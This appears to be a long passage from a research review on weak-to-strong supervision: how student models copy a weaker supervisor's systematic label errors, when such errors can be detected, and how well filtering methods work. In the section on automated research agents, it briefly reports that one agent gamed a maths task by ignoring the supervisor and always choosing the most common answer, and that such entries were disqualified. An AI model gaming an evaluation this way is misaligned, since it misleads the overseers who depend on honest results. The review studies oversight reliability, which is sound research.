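Suppose two supervisors in the running example both accept every cited answer and make independent random errors on 5% of the others. Each is 90.5% accurate. Counting only their final verdicts, they agree on 91.5% of answers, compared with 82.8% expected by chance. So

CAPA = (0.9145 − 0.828) ÷ (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.50.

Without the citation rule, the score would be about 0. But you can't infer the rule from a score of 0.50, because two supervisors that had memorised the same 500 unrelated false facts could also get that score.

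Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 language models on MMLU-Pro and another set of difficult reasoning tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend held within individual subjects, and question difficulty explained little of it. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

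Faulty answer keys may account for part of the trend. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a growing share of their supposed errors, and good models tend to give the same right answer to those questions. The evidence from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* concerns one of the same two benchmarks, but the paper also found that the key was right on most of the questions that every model missed.

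Shared mistakes can affect labels directly when one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

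### Does a different supervisor help the student?

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed from the supervisor's. One explanation is that the two models had learned different things. On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points from weak labels, compared with 11.2 from true labels. A student that combined everything learned from true labels with every right answer from its supervisor would have gained 14.1 points. The supervisors therefore answered some questions correctly that the students got wrong even after training on true labels.

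The experiment doesn't establish that the difference between the model and its supervisor causes the gain. Testing this would require making the model less similar to its supervisor without changing its ability, and Goel and colleagues know of no good way to do that.

Low similarity before training also doesn't protect against systematic errors. A student that has never favoured citations may at first share none of its supervisor's mistakes, which gives a CAPA near 0, but it can still learn the citation rule from the weak labels. CAPA only compares the two models' current behaviour, so it doesn't measure whether the student can learn the supervisor's errors.

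### How much is agreement between two models worth?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the mistake that matters most when one model checks another: both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

rate of false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

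The first term is the rate at which both supervisors err when their errors are independent, and the second is the increase when their errors tend to coincide. In the running example, each of the two supervisors accepts 14.5% of false answers. If their errors were independent, both would accept 2.1% of false answers. Because of the citation rule, both accept 10.2%, so ρ is about 0.66.

The researchers measured these quantities for pairs drawn from 15 open models, on subjects from simple facts to film reviews. On average, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, largely because the models tended to say yes. Correcting for this tendency lowered the figure to 13.3%. Independent errors would account for 9.3 percentage points of that and correlated errors for the other 4.0, so most of the false agreement came from how often each model was wrong. The average correlation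 was 0.25, well below that of the invented supervisors.

Agreement between two models was still weak evidence that a claim was true on the harder subjects. On three of the data sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, compared with under 3% on simple facts.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. They used probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activations. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors (0.26 compared with 0.36), but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Adding more judges may also help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli (2026) in which nine frontier models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

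### All three properties in the same labels

These results don't show how many errors are both confident and learnable. If 30% of a supervisor's errors are confident and 30% follow a learnable rule, the share with both properties could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. Research on noisy labels usually works from finished labels with no record of how sure the labeller was, and studies that measure confident errors don't usually train a student to see whether it copies them.

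Gorbett and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two models' activations to find the false claims among those that both models' probes had accepted. It scored 0.82 (0.5 is guessing) on the subjects it was trained on, so the shared errors did have a recognisable pattern. It scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on new subjects, which suggests that much of the pattern was specific to a subject.

A score based only on the probes' confidence did nearly as well on familiar subjects, at 0.77 with one type of probe. So on many of the shared errors, at least one probe must have been relatively unsure. This is a reason to doubt that most shared errors are made with high confidence. But the experiment didn't train a student on the accepted claims, so it can't show which errors a student would have copied.

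A direct test would take the labels a supervisor gave with high confidence and use trusted labels to find the wrong ones. Researchers could then train a student on half the data and check whether it repeated the supervisor's errors on the other half, including on questions it had answered correctly before training. Errors that passed this test would have all three properties for that student, and their share of the supervisor's mistakes would show how serious the problem is in practice.

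## Can such errors be found without any trusted labels?

To find these errors without trusted labels, a developer needs an assumption about the supervisor, the student or the task, because the inputs and weak labels alone are not enough. The weak labels usually can't confirm that assumption.

### Two worlds with the same data

In the running example, half of the 1,000 cited answers are false. Imagine another world that differs only in its facts, so that all 1,000 are true. The answers have the same wording in both worlds, and the supervisor gives them the same labels with the same confidence.

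| | Half-false world | All-true world |
|---|---|---|
| Cited answers that the supervisor marks correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cited answers that are false | 500 | 0 |
| Wrong labels in the whole data set | 950 | 450 |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 90.5% | 95.5% |

A detection method that uses only the inputs and weak labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it flags the same labels. If it finds all 500 systematic errors in the half-false world, it raises 500 false alarms in the all-true world. This applies to loss, confidence, agreement and any other statistic computed from the inputs and weak labels. More labels from the same supervisor don't help, because they also look the same in both worlds.

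A few trusted labels would show whether many of the cited answers are false. If half of them are false and a person checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand.

A student's general training is another source of information. If it included text by people who knew the facts, that text will differ between the two worlds. But if everyone who wrote about the subject shared the supervisor's misconception, the student's knowledge can't distinguish the two worlds.

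### When the wrong label is the most likely one

The same problem arises whenever the chance of a wrong label depends on the input. For an answer x, let p(x) be the chance that it is true. Let a(x) be the chance that the supervisor rejects it if it is true, and b(x) the chance that the supervisor accepts it if it is false. Menon and colleagues show that the chance of the weak label "correct" is then

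w(x) = (1 − a(x)) × p(x) + b(x) × (1 − p(x)).

A developer can estimate w from the weak labels, but w depends on three unknowns, p, a and b. For cited answers, w is 1, which fits both the half-false world (p = 0.5, a = 0, b = 1) and the all-true world (p = 1, a = 0, any b).

If an answer is certainly false, p is 0 and w equals b. A student that fits the weak labels as well as possible will predict whichever label is more common, so its verdict is right if b is below one half and wrong if b is above. The table shows the effect on false cited answers, for a student that can tell them from true ones.

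| Chance that the supervisor accepts a false cited answer | Supervisor's accuracy on these answers | Student's accuracy on these answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, training turns an unreliable supervisor into a student that is always wrong. Extra labels only make the student more certain.

With more than two classes, the correct label can remain the most common one even when most labels are wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) show in *Label Noise* that with ten classes and evenly spread errors, a student can still learn the correct labels when almost 90% of its training labels are wrong. With enough data, ordinary training produces a student whose error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most the share of inputs on which the most likely weak label is wrong. With two classes, no method can guarantee an excess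 of less than half that share.

Human labels may do well by this measure. Zhu and colleagues examined the noisiest set of CIFAR-10N labels, about 40% of which are wrong, and estimated that the most likely label was wrong on at most about 4% of images. A linear classifier trained on these labels without noise correction reached 95.7% accuracy, using features from DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels.

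This suggests that people's mistakes on photographs are mostly recoverable. But Zhu and colleagues describe the 4% figure as a conjecture, and they needed the true labels to estimate it. A developer without trusted labels couldn't tell whether the mistakes in a new data set were as recoverable.

### What bounded noise does and does not guarantee

The citation error breaks Menon and colleagues' bounded-noise assumption, under which a(x) + b(x) is less than 1 for every input. The assumption is most useful when a and b are equal at each input, so that the risk of a wrong label depends on the answer but not on whether it is true. Both rates must then be below one half, and the truth is always the more likely label. Menon and colleagues prove that a student which learns to predict such labels as well as possible also learns the truth. If f is the highest flip rate at any input, then

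excess error on the truth ≤ excess error on the weak labels ÷ (1 − 2f),

where excess error is the amount by which the student's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. With f at 5%, the excess error can grow by a factor of 1.1. With f at 45%, it can grow by a factor of 10, and the guarantee disappears as f approaches 50%.

When a and b differ, the assumption guarantees less. Suppose a supervisor accepts every true cited answer and 60% of the false ones. The error rates sum to 0.6, so the assumption holds, and the labels carry information because the supervisor accepts true answers more often than false ones. But most false cited answers still get the wrong label. A developer who knew the error rates could correct for this by trusting only answers with an estimated acceptance rate above 80%, but the weak labels don't reveal the error rates.

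*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that no method can overcome this in general. Let ρ be an upper limit on a(x) + b(x). Any method that uses only weak labels, however many, has an expected excess error of at least ρ/16 on some problem.

Their proof also uses two worlds. With ρ at 0.5, the worlds differ on one kind of answer:

- In one world, two-thirds of these answers are true. The supervisor rejects a quarter of the true ones and all of the false ones, so it accepts 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of them.
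- In the other, one-third are true. The supervisor accepts all of the true ones and a quarter of the false ones, which is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of them.

The weak labels split evenly in both worlds, but the better guess is "correct" in one and "incorrect" in the other. The proof holds even if the data include other inputs whose true labels are certain. Those inputs could be used to estimate the flip rates if the rates were the same everywhere, but here they vary from input to input.

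The guaranteed loss is small, about 3 percentage points when ρ is 0.5. Im and Grigas also prove that, with enough data, ordinary training loses at most 3ρ compared with the best model of its type. This upper limit is 48 times the guaranteed loss, so the two limits give little information about the loss on any particular data set. The results do show that filtering or correcting labels can't remove the loss in every case without a further assumption.

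Even with class-conditional noise, the weak labels may not determine the best classifier. If a developer knows how common each true class is but not the flip rates, the weak labels determine the best classifier only when there are two equally common classes (Bakshi and Maity, 2023, *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*). The developer has to learn from another source that the classes are equally common. In the running example, half the answers are true, but 55% have the weak label "correct".

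### Would several weak labels for each answer help?

Under strict conditions, a developer can work out the flip rates from several labels per input. With two labels from equally reliable supervisors, the developer can measure how often one supervisor accepts an answer and how often both do. That gives two numbers for the three unknowns p, a and b, and a third label supplies a third number.

*InstanT* (2023) proves that two labels per input are too few and three are enough. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) gives a general requirement of 2C − 1 labels for C classes, so ten classes would need 19. Even with enough labels, the data don't show which class is which, so the developer needs a further assumption, such as that the supervisors are right more often than wrong.

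The labels must also carry information about the truth, and the supervisors' errors must be independent. The citation error violates both conditions. Three supervisors that follow the citation rule accept every cited answer, just as three accurate supervisors would if every cited answer were true.

When each example has only one label, *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* takes additional labels from that example's nearest neighbours. But a cited answer's nearest neighbours may well be other cited answers, whose labels come from the same rule.

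### Choosing a supervisor

A developer may only need to know which supervisor to use, or whether a student would improve on it, rather than to find every wrong label. Li and Cai show that unlabelled data isn't always enough to answer these questions either.

The answers depend on how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent, which the supervisor's accuracy doesn't show. Their example has three features, u, z and v. Each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two supervisors predict

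g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v.

The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The two worlds differ only in the truth, which is f = u/2 + v in one and f = −(u/2 + v) in the other.

The average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference between a prediction and the truth. If f = u/2 + v, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5u + z, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student is off by 1.5u + z − v, so the student's error is 4.25. The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's, which is −1 here.

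| | f = u/2 + v | f = −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| **Gain** | **−1** | **3** |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| **Gain** | **3** | **−1** |

Dropping v makes the student less accurate if supervisor 1 has the right coefficient on it, and more accurate if the coefficient has the wrong sign. Without trusted labels, any method for predicting whether the student will improve must be wrong at least half the time in one of these two cases.

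The larger gain doesn't identify the better supervisor. If f = u/2 + v, supervisor 2 has a gain of 3, but its student's error is almost twice that of supervisor 1's student.

Mixing the two supervisors' labels works better than using either alone. The best mix gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. Equal weights give an error only 0.25 above that of the best mix in each world. No method without trusted labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

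### How many trusted labels does a developer need?

One exact trusted label is enough in this example. The two possible truths are nonzero and have opposite signs at every input, so the true value at any one input shows which world is real. In general, trusted labels may be noisy, and the developer needs enough of them to estimate the missing information about the truth.

Li and Cai find that the number depends on the decision:

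- To decide whether training will improve on the supervisor, the number grows with σ²/γ², where σ² is the noise in the trusted labels and γ is the distance of the gain from zero. Halving γ means four times as many labels.
- To decide how to weight several supervisors, the expected loss from n trusted labels is roughly proportional to σ²d/n. Here d measures how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved. With m supervisors, d is at most m − 1, however many features the student has.

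Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce d. Overlap between supervisors can also reduce the number of trusted labels needed. In simulations of the first decision, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors when they all raised the same question about the truth. When each raised a separate question, the number needed rose from 175 to 749.

Finding rare errors takes more labels if the developer chooses inputs at random. If a group makes up a share s of the data, a random sample of n inputs has probability (1 − s)ⁿ of missing it entirely. False cited answers make up 5% of the running example, so 90 trusted labels have about a 1% chance of missing them all. For an error that affects 0.1% of the data, the developer would need about 4,600 labels to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%.

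Li and Cai's formulas apply to squared error and to one linear learner shared by all the supervisors, such as a final layer trained on fixed features. All their experiments use synthetic data. The formulas therefore can't give a label count for an ordinary fine-tuned language model, but the two-worlds argument applies to any student.

### Learning from neighbouring answers

Assumptions about the data and the student can make it possible to tell the two worlds apart, for example that similar inputs have the same true label and that the student treats them alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses such an assumption to bound the student's error.

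They first define each input's neighbours, which might be its paraphrases. Within one true class, call an input good if its weak label is right and bad if it is wrong. The class satisfies their expansion condition if every large enough set U of good inputs that a student might answer correctly satisfies

share of bad inputs with a neighbour in U > c × share of good inputs in U,

where c is a constant. A large c means that the bad inputs have many good neighbours. A student that gives neighbours the same answer then can't copy the wrong labels without also getting good inputs wrong, which makes it disagree with their weak labels.

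For a student that always treats neighbours alike, Lang and colleagues prove under some further conditions that

true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 3c/2),

where α is the share of weak labels in the class that are wrong and must be below one half. Suppose α is 14.5%, as for false answers in the running example, and the student disagrees with 15% of the weak labels. If c is 0.8, its true error is at most 12.1%, so it must have corrected some of the supervisor's mistakes.

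This applies to the citation error if we treat an answer with its citation and the same answer without it as neighbours. Suppose the data include two uncited versions of each of the 500 false cited answers, and the supervisor rejects 95% of the uncited versions. The student has three simple options.

| What the student does with the false answers | Cited labels it disagrees with | Uncited labels it disagrees with | Total |
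|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every version | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Accepts every version | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Accepts only the cited version | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A student that must judge all versions of an answer the same way fits the labels best by rejecting them, which is correct. This works only if the right labels outnumber the wrong ones. With only one uncited version of each answer, the student would fit the labels better by accepting everything, because it would then disagree with 475 labels instead of 525.

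The weak point is the last row of the table, where a student that can represent the citation fits best by accepting only the cited version. Students copied simulable errors in much the same way in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. A developer could train the student to ignore citations, but would first have to know that citations were the problem and were unrelated to the truth.

With that knowledge, the developer could tell the two worlds apart without any trusted labels by removing the citations and asking the supervisor to judge the 1,000 answers again. The supervisor would reject about 500 of them in the half-false world and about 50 in the all-true world.

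The method still works only if removing a citation leaves the true label unchanged. Under some marking schemes, a claim is correct only if it has a source. In a third hypothetical world with such a scheme, half of the cited answers could be correct only because of their citations. The supervisor would reject the same 500 answers once the citations were removed, even though its original labels for them were all correct.

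### Evidence for the expansion condition

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. If the counts were equal, it gave no label.

A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly by giving all its weight to those two words. The experiment instead used a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a language model that represents the meaning of a passage. The researchers generated paraphrases as neighbours to measure expansion.

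| True class | Wrong weak labels | Student's error | Measured expansion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 4% | 0.85 |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 35% | 0.50 |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. The student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews but made slightly more errors than the supervisor on positive ones. The theory's limits on the student's error were 5% and 37%, so they correctly indicated which class would improve.

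This is one small experiment, and the researchers needed true labels to measure expansion because they had to know which weak labels were wrong. A developer without trusted labels can assume the condition holds but can't check it this way. The researchers also only approximated c, because finding the set with the lowest expansion would have taken too much computation.

### A student that already favours the truth

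In Bayesian terms, the student weighs its prior belief in the truth against the weak labels, and each label shifts the odds between explanations of how the supervisor works.

Suppose the student considers two explanations for the supervisor's labels. In the first, the supervisor judges truth and makes random errors 5% of the time. In the second, the supervisor also accepts anything with a citation. The student then sees a cited answer that it knows to be false, labelled "correct". This label has a probability of 0.05 under the first explanation and 1 under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the citation rule by 20.

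If the student starts with odds of a million to one against the citation rule, five such labels are enough to make the rule more likely than not, because 20⁵ is 3.2 million. At a trillion to one, it takes ten labels, and the running example contains 500.

Knowing the truth can even help the student learn the supervisor's mistake. If the student is only 90% sure that each of these answers is false, each label multiplies the odds that the supervisor has this habit by about 7, so the student needs eight labels to overcome the million-to-one prior against it. A student that knows more recognises the habit sooner, and ordinary training rewards it for predicting that habit.

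The prior gives lasting protection only if the student can't represent the rule behind the supervisor's errors or assigns that rule zero probability. The student can then fit the errors only as noise, and the truth may be the best remaining explanation of the labels. But a very strong student can represent more of its supervisor's error patterns, so with enough weak labels it should learn to copy them.

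Real training doesn't follow these calculations exactly, and limiting how closely a student fits its labels can delay copying. Zeinalpour and Najafi list stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage a close fit) and early stopping among the advantages theorists have given students.

Label refinement uses the student's prior more directly. The student sees some weakly labelled examples and then writes new labels itself. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* models the student as holding several concepts of the task, with the examples shifting its belief between them. Wrong concepts generally keep some weight, so the new labels remain biased. The paper also constructs a procedure that would converge on the truth without true labels for the new task. But the procedure requires the mathematical form of each concept's outputs, and the paper describes it as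 idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks.

Another option is to limit the total influence of the weak labels. If together they could change the odds by a factor of at most 1,000, a million-to-one prior against the citation rule would still leave odds of at least 1,000 to one against it, however many labels there were. The limit would also restrict what the student could learn about the task, and the developer would have to decide how much to trust the supervisor.

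## Which methods catch some of these errors, and at what cost?

The outside information needed to catch a systematic error can come from trusted labels on another data set, what the student learned in earlier training, other supervisors, or a person who checks some of the labels. Most studies of these methods score a filter on all errors together, so a filter with a good overall score could still keep all 500 false cited answers in the running example.

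### Predicting errors from the supervisor's internal state

A trust function gives each weak label a score for how likely it is to be right. The simplest trust function is the supervisor's own confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead train a small neural network on the supervisor's internal state, which may contain signs of a mistake that its final probabilities don't show. The method has four steps.

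1. The supervisor answers questions from a source data set with trusted labels, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the supervisor's internal state for each answer, as the list of numbers in its last layer at the final token.
3. They train the small network to predict from those numbers whether the answer is right.
4. They apply the network to the supervisor's answers on new questions, which have no trusted labels, and train the student on the answers with the highest scores.

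One test used MMLU as the source and took the new questions from five other multiple-choice collections. The supervisor, OLMo2-1B, averaged only 43.1% on the new questions. The table shows the results for the student, OLMo2-13B.

| Labels used to train the student | Average accuracy | OpenBookQA only | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 65.4% | 75.9% |
| Weak labels, unfiltered | 74.7% | 54.2% | 79.8% |
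| Weak labels, filtered by confidence | 75.1% | 55.4% | 80.0% |
| Weak labels, filtered by trust | 80.9% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.5% |

Trust filtering did almost as well as true labels, though the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.026). About four fifths of its advantage over unfiltered labels came from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions on which the unfiltered labels hurt the student a lot.

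The trust function's AUC (the ranking score used earlier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) also varied between collections. It was at least 0.996 on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, another set of science questions, but only 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations.

The scores may be near-perfect because the trust function trained on some of the questions it later scored. MMLU's large training file includes questions from other collections, including ARC and OpenBookQA. This overlap would also explain why, with another supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, training on MMLU gave a higher average AUC (0.92) than training on each collection's own questions (0.82). Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to MMLU's size.

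The results on SciQ and SocialIQA are probably a better guide to how the method would do on new data. On these datasets, trust filtering improved on unfiltered labels by 1.7 and 1.1 points, while confidence filtering improved on them by 0.2 and 0.5.

The main drawback is the need for trusted source data. In a test on chess puzzles, 100 labelled examples gave an AUC of 0.76, 1,000 gave 0.84 and 50,000 gave 0.96. The source data also has to have the same format as the new task. A trust function trained on chess scored 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. In the multiple-choice tests, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used true labels to decide how many examples to keep, though not which ones.

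Whether a trust function would catch the false cited answers depends on the source data and on the supervisor's internal state.

- Suppose half of the cited answers in the source are false, and the supervisor's internal state differs between true and false ones. The trust function can then pick out the 500 errors.
- Suppose the internal state shows only that there is a citation. Every cited answer then gets a score of about 0.5, compared with 0.95 for uncited ones. A filter that keeps 9,000 labels drops all 1,000 cited answers, so it removes the 500 errors at the cost of 500 right labels.
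- Suppose nearly all of the cited answers in the source are true. The trust function then learns that labels on cited answers are reliable, and the filter keeps every error.

So the source has to contain the error itself, not just the feature that causes it. A developer who takes source data from carefully edited reference works could easily end up in the third case.

### Do internal states differ for confident errors?

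The first case requires the supervisor to represent a false cited answer differently from a true one. Research on hallucination suggests that models often don't do this when they rely on a learned association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to complete 12,293 factual sentences and sorted the wrong answers into two types.

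An associated error comes from a strong link the model has learned. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name and the city often appear together. An unassociated error does not come from such a link, as when a model outputs a random city for a person it has learned nothing about. To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

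With LLaMA-3-8B, existing detectors had AUCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. The model's internal states for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not.

A single score for both types would have hidden this. Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers, and the AUC for all errors together is the average of the two AUCs, weighted by the number of errors of each type. A detector that scored 0.60 on associated errors and 0.90 on the rest would have an overall AUC of

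0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85.

That looks like a good detector, but it would do little better than chance on the associated errors.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the strength of an association. They invented 20,000 people and trained language models on the biographies of some of them. A person's surname determined a fact such as their birthplace with probability ρ, and otherwise the fact was random. Some of the detectors they tested, which included linear probes of the model's internal state, worked well when ρ was 0, but most did badly when it was 0.9. Fine-tuning the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective. Models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

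Both studies concern facts that a model recalls, not its verdicts on someone else's answers. A supervisor could accept a cited answer while still representing it as doubtful. But if the citation convinces the supervisor early in processing, the supervisor may represent true and false cited answers the same way, which is the second case above. The trust function could then do no better than drop every cited answer.

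### Correcting labels with the student's prior knowledge

The student may already have the information to classify many cited answers as false. Several methods from the automated weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues use this information. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents devised and tested these methods over 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the main task was chat preference, on which human-tuned methods had reached a PGR of only 0.23.

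One of the agents' methods models instance-dependent noise and reached a PGR of 0.78. The weak labels alone can't determine p (the chance that an answer is true), a (the chance that the supervisor rejects a true answer) and b (the chance that it accepts a false answer), so the method takes a first estimate of p from the student.

1. Before any training, ask the student each question with several prompt templates and with the options in both orders. The average response gives the estimate of p.
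2. Fit a and b to the weak labels, and let them vary with four features: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average opinion, how stable that opinion is, and whether it agrees with the weak label.
3. Combine the weak label with the student's opinion using Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, use its new predictions to re-estimate a and b, and repeat once.

For an answer that the supervisor marks correct, the third step gives

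P(answer is true) = (1 − a) × p ÷ [(1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p)].

Suppose the student initially gives a false cited answer a 10% chance of being true. The result depends on the estimates of a and b.

| Assumed behaviour of the supervisor | a | b | P(answer is true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 5% errors everywhere | 5% | 5% | 68% |
| Makes errors at its average rates for the whole data set | 4.5% | 14.5% | 42% |
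| Accepts every cited answer | 0% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the method detects that the supervisor's verdict is uninformative and uses the student's instead. None of the four features records whether an answer has a citation, but in the running example the supervisor's confidence indicates this, because it is 0.99 on cited answers and 0.95 on the rest. The student classifies about half of the answers in the 0.99 group as false, while the supervisor accepts all of them. The best-fitting values are therefore a = 0 and b = 1, so the method would correct most of the 500 errors.

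If confidence were the same on both kinds of answer, the method would separate them less well, and its estimates would be closer to the middle row. The method also can't correct an error that the student shares. If the student gives the false answer a 90% chance of being true, the last row becomes 90%.

### Keeping labels that fit the student's representation

Another of the agents' methods, which they called overlap density, filters labels instead of correcting them. It reached a PGR of 0.75. It scores each example on four signals, adds up the scores with different weights, and keeps the top half:

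- how well a simple classifier can predict the weak label from the student's internal representation, when that label is held out;
- how many of the example's nearest neighbours in that representation have the same weak label;
- how close those neighbours are;
- how near the supervisor's uncertainty is to a chosen middle level.

The first two signals favour labels that the student finds predictable, which helps against random errors but not simulable ones, which they also favour. The fourth signal works against very confident labels. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two classes is 0 when the supervisor is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split. The target is half the maximum, about 0.35, which corresponds to a probability of 0.89 for the chosen label. A comment in the agents' pseudocode gives the reason as "too confident → shortcut".

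Three of the signals apply to the running example as follows, assuming each answer's neighbours match it both in whether they are true and in whether they have a citation.

| Signal | False cited answer | Uncited answer, right label | Uncited answer, random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of the weak label | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Neighbours with the same label | 100% | 95% | 5% |
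| Distance from the target entropy | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The false cited answers get the best scores on the first two signals and the worst on the third. The third signal's penalty grows with the square of the distance and is almost four times as large for cited answers as for uncited ones. Whether the filter keeps the false cited answers depends on the weights. If it drops them, it also drops the true cited answers, because their scores are the same.

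This defence works only if the supervisor is more confident in the answers it gets systematically wrong. If it gave every label a confidence of 0.95, the fourth signal would not distinguish between labels, and the result would depend on the first two signals.

### Why a high PGR may not mean fewer systematic errors

Other methods in the same study also scored high but would probably strengthen the citation rule. One reached a PGR of 0.68 by training first on the half of the labels with the highest supervisor confidence. In the running example, that half contains all 500 systematic errors.

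Another method reached 0.62 by treating examples as more reliable the more their loss falls during training. If a student initially assigns 90% probability to the truth, its loss on a false cited answer falls from 2.30 to 0.01, while its loss on a correct uncited label falls only from 0.11 to 0.05. This method would therefore treat the systematic errors as more reliable than any of the correct labels.

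A more elaborate method, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for confidence and for reversing its preference when two replies swap places. Swapping the replies, like shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question, exposes a habit of choosing the first reply but not a preference for replies with citations.

These methods could all do well on the chat data because the supervisor there made many kinds of error, and removing the scattered ones may have been enough to raise PGR. The agents also saw the PGR of every attempt, so they could keep whatever suited this data set. Some agents went further, including one on a maths task that ignored the supervisor and always chose the most common answer to each problem. Wen and colleagues detected and disqualified such entries.

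Results on other tasks were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried the instance-dependent noise model at production scale, on a data set of helpful chat replies with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 as the student. The method improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. The student's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked the student only for a one-token choice between A and B, and suspect that they failed to draw out what it knew. Letting it reason first might give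 a stronger signal, but they haven't tried this.

EleutherAI got worse results from filters that resemble the first two overlap-density signals. It trained a linear probe and a 50-nearest-neighbour classifier to predict the weak labels from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. For each one, it dropped the 10% of labels that the classifier disagreed with most. It also tried TopoFilter, a published method based on neighbours. All three filters generally did worse than plain training on the weak labels, though they helped on a few data sets.

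In the running example, this kind of filter would drop all the random errors but none of the systematic ones, just as a small-loss filter would.

EleutherAI also tried replacing the labels. Students trained on the simple classifiers' predictions did poorly too. In another test, EleutherAI relabelled the data with the student's own predictions and trained a fresh copy on them. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement, possibly because plain training already elicits most of the student's knowledge about these tasks.

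The difference between these results and a PGR of 0.75 may not be due to the two extra signals in overlap density, because the studies used different students and data, and the agents had true scores to guide them. EleutherAI concludes that even when a student generalises well, a developer needs a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision to confirm it.

### Requiring supervisors and neighbours to agree

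Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, combine agreement between supervisors with agreement among similar examples. Their student learns to judge single steps in a chain of reasoning about biology, such as whether switching off one gene will affect another. Experts can't check millions of such steps, so the researchers used two kinds of supervisor:

- A large language model, Qwen3-32B, judged each step under three different prompts.
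- Three smaller models continued the reasoning from each step several times. A step counted as correct if at least about half of the continuations reached the right final answer.

The method sorts the steps into four groups, according to whether the supervisors agree on the step itself and whether they tend to agree on its 20 nearest neighbours. Training only on the group where they do both used about 62% of the labels. The student then chose the best of eight chains of reasoning on a new type of cell. This gave an F1 score of about 64%, roughly the same as training on all the labels.

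A second version chose whole chains of reasoning to represent the four groups more evenly. Training on 100,000 chains gave an accuracy of about 64.5%, barely above the 64.0% from training on the full set of 351,000.

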